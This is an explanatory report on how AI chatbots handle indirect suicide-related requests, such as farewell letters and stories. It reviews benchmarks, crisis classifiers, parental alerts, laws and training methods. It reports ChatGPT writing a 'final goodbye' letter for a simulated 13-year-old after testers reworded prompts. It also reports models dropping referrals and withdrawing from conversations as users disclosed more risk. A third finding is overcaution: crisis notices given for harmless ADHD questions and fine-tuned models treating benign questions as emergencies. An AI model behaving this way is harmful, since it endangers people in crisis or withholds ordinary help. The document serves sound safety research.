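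For now, poor recognition seems to be the better explanation when the user has only hinted at suicide. When the user has spoken about it openly, the rival explanation, that the model has not learned that the task is unsafe, seems better supported. Improving recognition needs training on whole conversations in which the signs are scattered or faint, while someone must decide that a task is unsafe before a model can be taught to treat it that way.

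That decision may help explain why Transluce found that farewell notes were rare and fiction was common. Asking for a note after a disclosure is close to explicitly asking for help with suicide, so developers can mark the note as harmful with some confidence, and existing refusal training may already partly cover such requests. Developers have no comparable basis for marking a story as harmful.

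## Crisis banners, referrals and alerts in chatbot apps

Companies can try to make up for gaps in a model's training by adding software to the app that monitors conversations and responds to signs of a crisis. These additions help some users, but most of them, like refusal training, work only if the user's words reveal the danger.

### What an app can add

Most of these features start with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a message is to show, for example, suicidal intent. If the estimate passes a threshold, the app reacts. Anthropic told Axios that it has invested in classifiers "designed to recognize signs of crisis and surface support in real time."

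Classifiers learn from labeled examples, much as models learn to refuse, so a request for a warm letter will tend to get a low risk estimate unless the classifier also processes the user's earlier messages. Safety filters can also react to the wrong signal. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tested one model that returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

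A resource banner appears once the app detects a crisis. It doesn't have to change the chatbot's reply, so it can appear directly above a reply that contains a farewell note. Banners also fail to appear for some people who express suicidal thoughts. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, cites a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner for only 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal ideation.

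A referral is part of the reply itself. The model may write one because of its training or the app's standing instructions. Either way, it will do so only if it treats the conversation as a crisis, and it might not treat it that way while helping to word a letter.

Alerts go to someone other than the user. OpenAI can email, text or send a push notification to a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if its systems flag what it calls "high-risk situations." A false alarm does much more damage than an unnecessary banner because it exposes a private conversation, which could endanger a teenager with an abusive parent. A company therefore has good reason to require stronger evidence to alert a parent than to show a banner, and an indirect request provides very little. Parental alerts also don't help adults such as Sophie Rottenberg.

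### The same models in the app and through the API

Most outside evaluators test only the API, but Transluce's privileged access let it study the consumer apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind too.

Transluce found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. There may be exceptions, since an app could make one behavior rarer and another more common. The comparison measures all of an app's additions together, so it can't show whether a particular classifier works. But it weakens the assumption that API tests exaggerate the danger because they leave out the app's protections.

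The result makes sense for indirect requests, because if the classifier misses one, the same model writes the same letter in both places. The apps were more cautious in Cantor and colleagues' tests, where most questions stated their subject directly.

Transluce could not make this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o because the companies had already removed them from their apps. If the old apps had strong safeguards, the public has seen less improvement than the API results suggest. The API results could also understate the improvement, for example if an app's memory feature led an old model to build on a user's delusions from one chat to the next.

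OpenAI told Axios that Transluce's report "shows encouraging progress" and that it has more work underway with clinicians and researchers. Google pointed to its years of helping people find crisis support and said it was taking the same approach with its AI tools. Neither statement, as Axios published it, addressed the finding about the apps. Anthropic's remark about classifiers comes closest to addressing it, but a classifier could bring up support as designed while the model still writes the note.

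### Incomplete referrals in DistressBench

DistressBench tests what a model does after a user reveals distress. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 have one user message and nearly all the rest have three. Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good final reply, such as naming a suitable crisis service. The lists average about ten criteria. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own.

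Clinicians weighted each criterion by its importance in that conversation, and three automated judges decided by majority whether the reply met it:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

If a conversation had criteria weighted 20, 10 and 10, a reply that met the first two would score 75%.

The best of the 25 models scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Replies by clinicians scored 98.7%, although they could see the criteria and the models could not. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content, but 70.3% of those for pointing to usable resources and only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Testing only for harmful replies would miss most of this shortfall.

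In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. The models often left out something more specific than these referrals.

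Failures to offer any route to human help were much rarer. In the sample, 5.5% of conversations included no such route at any point, and 18% had none in the final reply. If the sample is typical, and if the replies that met every resource criterion did offer a route, these figures come to about 2% and 6% of all conversations in which the model recognized the crisis.

In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A model could easily do something similar with an indirect request, such as giving the crisis line when the user first mentions suicidal thoughts but leaving it out three messages later, when the user asks for the letter.

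Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize what their replies had lacked. They showed a model two replies, its own and one that met a criterion it had failed, without revealing which was which. Of the scoring weight the models had lost, 85% was on criteria they could apply correctly when told about them, even though they had not preferred the reply that met them. Only 4.1% was on criteria they could not apply. When explaining their choices about resources, the models explicitly defended leaving them out 39.4% of the time.

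This fits the view that many models detect a crisis but have not learned how to respond to it. A shorter reply might sometimes be better, and Rein and colleagues leave that question to clinicians. Their scoring favors longer replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion.

DistressBench tested models outside their consumer apps. In those apps, a banner might have supplied some of the missing crisis-line numbers, but not a safety step that depended on the user's circumstances. The published results cover how models respond to distress, but not how often they write a farewell letter for someone who has disclosed distress.

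### Referrals in ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which shows directly what a company can change in an app. It is a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features, rather than a separate model, that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it estimates belong to people aged 13 to 17.

Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts that summer and repeated the tests after the launch. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 distinct mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

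| Help in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave none of the three resources in about a quarter of the cases that warranted one, although it more often urged the teenager to tell an adult.

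Between the earlier and later replies, the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. A teenager who describes hopelessness without mentioning suicide may therefore get no hotline. The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends naming one whenever a message about suicide, eating disorders or a loss of touch with reality warrants it, even if the message contains no explicit trigger language.

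Chatbots can refer people to crisis resources too often. The psychiatrists thought none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. A teenager who keeps seeing crisis information while asking about concentration may stop reading it.

Before the launch, nearly every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral contained a follow-up question, often about whether the teenager was safe right then. After the launch, 13% of these replies did. This is a serious loss for indirect requests, because asking is the simplest way to find out what a letter is for.

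The launch may not have caused these changes. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, and OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in between. The institute also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored replies. Its clinical reviewers judged much of the later advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

The testers also wrote as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but the app never turned on the teen protections. A model can therefore repeat a fact from the conversation without that fact affecting the system that chooses the safeguards, and the same could happen when a user discloses suicidal thoughts.

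### How rarely parents received alerts

The institute also tried to find out when ChatGPT alerts a parent. Its testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

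Alerts did arrive during the longer tests. Before the launch, a linked account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, a different account sent 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a resource, and set off two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. One alert can cover a whole run of messages, so dividing two alerts by 251 prompts does not give a detection rate.

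The institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. This is plausible but not established, because the results could look much the same if every serious conversation had a small chance of triggering an alert. An account that sends hundreds of alarming messages would then have far more chances to trigger one than an account that holds a single conversation.

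OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later added this to a help page. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, so the lack of alerts from them is weak evidence of a detection failure. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

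Faster alerts are possible. In the institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. This would be much harder for a general chatbot with over a billion weekly users, and would produce many more mistakes in absolute numbers. But a three-day delay could outlast the period of acute risk. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

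These disclosures rarely led to an alert even though all of them were explicit, so a parent has little reason to expect one when a teenager only asks for help with an affectionate letter.

### A goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also uses the name Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a test of ChatGPT. The group set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. It classed 41% of the replies as harmful, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

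The researchers then reworded the prompts that had received acceptable replies. The share of all prompts that led to harmful replies, with or without rewording, rose from 41% to 82%. This means that about 49 of the 71 reworded prompts, or roughly seven in ten, led to harmful replies.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) lists a "final goodbye" letter among the chatbot's replies. Based on Tech Times UK's account, the letter seems to come from the stage that used reworded requests, not from the original 41%. This single example shows that ChatGPT can still write such a letter on an account registered to a child, but not how often it would. The 41% figure covers three subjects combined, so it isn't a rate for suicide-related requests.

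The institute reached a milder conclusion. It found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm in its tests, and that the main failure was in connecting teenagers with help. The two groups used different prompts and standards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate marked a reply as harmful if it contained information that could enable harmful behavior or presented such behavior as normal, even if the reply included a warning or a crisis panel. That rule seems right for a farewell letter, but it is stricter than most people would expect for general information about drugs.

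The center's test also produced only three alerts, all about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent account received two, the British account one, and the American and Canadian accounts none. With only one account in each country, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### State laws on crisis protocols

Moen counts two US state laws that require certain chatbots to have a plan for users in crisis. California's law, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts, also with a referral.

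Both referral duties depend on what the user has expressed. If a user discloses suicidal thoughts and later asks for a letter to their family, the disclosure should trigger the referral, but a crisis-line notice could satisfy that duty even if the chatbot then wrote the letter. If the user has disclosed nothing, the request for a letter probably triggers neither duty. California's requirement to prevent suicide-related content might cover a farewell note or a story about the user's death, but its wording is unclear. Both laws regulate companion chatbots, so a company could dispute whether they apply to a general assistant.

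States can also sue over what a company promised. Newsroom America reports that Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says its earlier research is helping the state's case. A claim about misleading parents could depend on whether features such as alerts worked as the company had led parents to expect, and may not require proof that the chatbot should have recognized a particular request.

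## What a safer reply to an indirect request looks like

A chatbot that suspects a requested letter or story is connected with a user's suicidal thoughts can decline the task, complete it with some words of concern, or pause it to ask about those thoughts directly and stay in the conversation. No policy suits everyone, because two people can send the same request and need quite different replies.

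### Three policies and four users

Declining has the advantage of being predictable, since the model never gives a suicidal person a finished note. A mistaken refusal is usually easy to repair, because a retiree who can't get help with a letter can write it alone. But a person in danger can also write a note without help, and a bare refusal gives them little reason to keep talking.

Completing the task with words of concern suits the many people who ask for innocent reasons. They get what they wanted, and a line about support barely inconveniences them. Someone in danger might listen longer to a chatbot that is helping them, but they would also get the note they asked for.

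Pausing to ask a question gives the chatbot information it lacks. The question delays a person with an ordinary reason by a few seconds, and it may be one that nobody else has asked someone at risk. But people can lie in reply, and the policy fails if the chatbot responds badly to a "yes".

| User and request | Decline | Complete with concern | Pause and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist wants a scene about a character's suicide | Blocks legitimate work | Helps, with a needless notice | Annoying, especially if repeated |
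| A bereaved person wants to write to a brother who died by suicide | May seem to forbid the subject | Helps, but could miss a second person at risk | Helps if the question is gentle |
| A person with a terminal illness wants letters for their children | Cruel | Usually right | Reasonable once, tactless every time |
| A user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts wants a farewell letter | Withholds the letter but may feel like rejection | Supplies the letter | Withholds the letter and opens a conversation |

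If the novelist has shown no sign of distress, the chatbot should just help. It can reasonably ask a question if the character starts to share the writer's own recent losses. The chatbot has more reason to ask the bereaved person a gentle question, because a major loss is itself a risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

The terminally ill parent is the hardest case for any rule about farewell letters, since the letters are about an expected death. A serious illness doesn't rule out suicidal thoughts, so it is worth asking once how the parent is coping. If the answer is reassuring, the chatbot should help with all the letters without asking again before each one.

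Pausing is clearly the best of the three options for a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot that asks a question and then writes the letter once the user says "I'm fine" has only delayed completing the task.

### The clinical case for asking

Asking about suicide in clinical settings does not bring on suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, according to a 2014 review cited by Judd and colleagues. This finding counters the common worry that asking will put the idea into someone's head. They also cite a 2020 analysis of randomized trials spanning nearly 50 years, which found that treatments that addressed suicide explicitly were consistently more effective than those that avoided discussing it. Another review found that treatments that addressed suicide directly meaningfully reduced attempts and deaths.

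This evidence largely rebuts the objection that asking about suicide is dangerous. But it doesn't show that a chatbot's question prevents suicides, because the studies concern clinical care, where someone can follow up on the answer.

Asking someone about suicidal thoughts doesn't always require a clinician. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which trains members of the public to ask the question, persuade the person to seek care and direct them to it. Someone they consulted suggested that chatbots might take this role instead of acting as emergency services. That seems a sensible limit on what to expect of a chatbot, since the role doesn't involve diagnosis or therapy.

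If a person says yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, clinicians often make a safety plan with them. Together they write down the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people who can support them and emergency contacts, and agree on how to make the means of suicide harder to reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan on its own.

Connection to other people can protect someone even when serious risk factors remain, such as depression or a recent loss. In research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, a "warm handoff," in which a provider personally connects the patient with further care, was significantly more effective than an electronic referral. A phone number in a chat window is much closer to an electronic referral. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, so helping her tell one other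 person might have mattered more than giving her a longer list of services.

### Whether writing about one's own suicide relieves or rehearses it

The evidence on asking people about suicide makes it hard to justify a ban on every story about it, because talking about the subject is not harmful in itself. But that evidence can't show that a story about the user's own death is safe. A question invites the user to say how they are, whereas a chatbot can write a whole story without finding out.

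Writing may relieve distress by giving a person some distance from it, or by producing something they can show to a friend or therapist. It may also be a rehearsal that reduces their fear of death. Both could be true of the same person at different times, and Transluce's gray-area label reflects that uncertainty.

The effect may depend on who does the writing. Someone who struggles to find their own words is doing something different from someone who reads a chatbot's polished scene, so evidence that writing helps the writer wouldn't show whether reading the chatbot's version helps.

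For now, a cautious chatbot could help a user in crisis write about their feelings without writing the scene of their death. This approach rests on a judgment about where the risk probably lies, and later research could show that it is too strict.

### A model that withdrew as users disclosed more

Judd and colleagues tested whether a model continues the conversation as clinical guidelines recommend. They took seven risk factors from an earlier analysis of suicide research: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury without intent to die, psychiatric hospitalization, a depression diagnosis, hopelessness and stressful life events. They wrote statements expressing these factors and arranged them in a sequence for each of five fictional clients.

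In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played the clients in conversations with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, putting each statement into their own words. After every reply, the participant marked whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion. This produced 829 scored replies.

Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the latest disclosure was past self-injury, the chance of an invitation was about 5% on the first turn and 0.8% on the seventh.

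The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support, and it became more likely to name the risk as the client disclosed more. It responded least reliably to some of the signs that matter most for indirect requests. On the first turn, it acknowledged past suicidal thoughts only about 27% of the time, compared with 85% for past self-injury. The odds that it gave a specific resource were about 40 times as high when a client mentioned a past attempt as when a client expressed hopelessness.

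The study covered one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven factors. Each reply had only one rater, and therapists playing clients can't show how a real person in crisis would take the reply. Every turn added a new risk factor, so the design can't separate the effect of more disclosures from that of a longer conversation. The model might have stopped inviting people to continue after seven messages on any topic.

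Sentio University's *Original Research* reports that none of six major models met basic clinical safety standards in crisis scenarios. But that comparison can't show whether those models would withdraw as users disclosed more risk, as OLMo 2 did. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* says the team chose OLMo 2 because its training data and code are public, so other researchers can look for the cause.

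The clients in this study only made disclosures and never asked for a letter or story. The results still give reason to be wary of a policy of declining such requests, because training a model to be cautious could make it disengage from the people it is meant to protect.

### Safe completion

OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. Refusal training rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Safe completion instead scores the reply itself for both safety and helpfulness (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

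The training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the relevant safety policy and chooses between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI discards the unsafe answers and trains the new model on the rest, without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. In the second stage, the model earns a reward for each reply:

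reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. A reply can help directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by supporting the user's well-being and offering good alternatives. An unsafe reply gets little or no credit, however helpful it is.

The next table applies this formula to a farewell letter requested after a disclosure. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if the letter's safety score is 0.1 | Reward if the letter's safety score is 1 |
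|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Refuses flatly | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pauses, asks and offers other help | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The method rewards pausing most only if the safety score reflects the danger. That is far from guaranteed, because an affectionate letter contains no dangerous information and looks unsafe only beside the earlier disclosure. Partial help, the method's main advantage for technical questions, doesn't work well here because even a vague letter can still serve as a farewell.

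Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained with safe completion was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and its safe replies were more helpful. Human reviewers who compared 2,000 pairs of replies found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

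The human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behavior. The automated results include figures for illicit behavior, erotic content, hate speech and sensitive information, but not for suicide or self-harm. Under one rule in the policy on wrongdoing, the model should disengage when a user clearly states an intent to do harm, and this rule would be harmful if a model applied it to suicide.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update made with more than 170 clinicians. It also describes new guidance to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. In 630 replies from difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the long-conversation test that OpenAI charted used explicit requests for instructions. The clinicians agreed on whether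 a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a careful reply may not satisfy all of them.

In an update announced in May 2026, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of the user's earlier distress, and to refuse it and guide the user toward support if the two together suggest danger. OpenAI also added "safety summaries," short factual notes that record serious warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones, for a limited time.

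In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. The tests probably included some indirect requests, but OpenAI doesn't report separate results for letters, fiction or other tasks, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT now handles a farewell letter well.

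### PsychoSafe

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the refusal but tries to make it supportive. It divides the reply into four parts: a kind but clear refusal, a brief calming or self-help step, suitable outside resources and a hopeful closing. For suicide and self-harm, it draws on safety planning and the question-and-refer method, among other approaches.

The researchers wrote 14 example replies and matched them to 8,019 harmful prompts from publicly available safety tests, 2,578 of them about suicide and self-harm. They then compared detailed instructions with fine-tuning (further training on the examples) as ways to get Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, to respond in this style.

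An automated judge scored the results on 500 prompts that the researchers had kept out of training, 100 from each of five subjects. The table shows the main results, where "grounding" means using a recognized psychological approach.

| Version | Refused | Gave outside resources | Grounding (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| With PsychoSafe instructions | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.56 | 4.52 |
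| Fine-tuned | 100% | 99.8% | 3.86 | 3.37 |

The instructions improved every measure. After fine-tuning, the model almost always refused and made referrals, but its replies were less relevant because it often used a generic crisis template. It sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as emergencies and assumed feelings the user hadn't expressed. Such replies could easily upset the bereaved person or the terminally ill parent.

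On a separate test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the instructions raised the share the model refused from 13.2% to 24%. The fine-tuned model refused only 3.6% of them, but it also refused only 17% of similar prompts that were unsafe, compared with 59% for the original model. It had learned the style for its five subjects without learning to recognize danger more generally.

Barmina and colleagues used only single prompts in their main test, so no earlier disclosure could change the meaning of a request. They checked the judge against two people on 50 replies and found moderate to substantial agreement. They did not study whether the replies helped anyone, and they caution that better scores don't establish clinical benefit.

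The four parts also don't specifically include a question about the user's safety or an invitation to keep talking, so PsychoSafe is a kinder way of declining rather than a full version of pausing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a related method that also keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### A reply to a request for a farewell letter

Suppose a user said earlier that they were having suicidal thoughts and now asks for a goodbye letter to their family. A good response could cover the first four steps below in one short message and the others over the next few turns.

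1. The chatbot responds to the person before the letter. It says that it is concerned, and that what they said earlier is the reason. This has clinical support, since acknowledging the risk openly shows that the chatbot takes the disclosure seriously and makes it easier to talk about.

2. It asks plainly whether they are thinking about suicide now and whether they are in immediate danger. The evidence for asking is good, although it comes from clinical settings. The clinician-written protocol in *Risk and Refusal* also includes a question about immediate safety.

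3. It says briefly that it won't write the letter, without scolding them. This is a judgment, because the research on asking doesn't test whether withholding a letter helps. The reason for doing so is that the user could act on a finished letter at once, while a needless delay does much less harm.

4. It helps them reach another person. If the danger is immediate, that means emergency services or a crisis line right away, and someone who can be with them. Otherwise, the chatbot can ask whom they trust and offer to help write a short message asking that person to call or come over. Connection has clinical support, but using the chatbot to draft the message is a judgment. It gives the user the writing help they came for and puts it to a safer use.

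5. It starts on the parts of a safety plan that can't wait, one question at a time. It might ask what has helped before, who could stay with them that night and how to put distance between them and anything they might use to hurt themselves. Safety planning is an established clinical practice, but it is something a person normally does with a trained professional. A chatbot should encourage them to finish the plan with one.

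6. It invites them to answer and keeps responding when they do. Clinical guidance favors continued discussion over withdrawal. How long a chatbot should continue is a judgment, because it shouldn't become the only one the person confides in.

The user may reply that the thoughts have passed and ask for the letter again. The chatbot can welcome the news without arguing and still decline to write the farewell letter, because people at risk can get better and worse within a single conversation. It could offer to help them write their family a letter that says how they have been feeling and asks for a reply.
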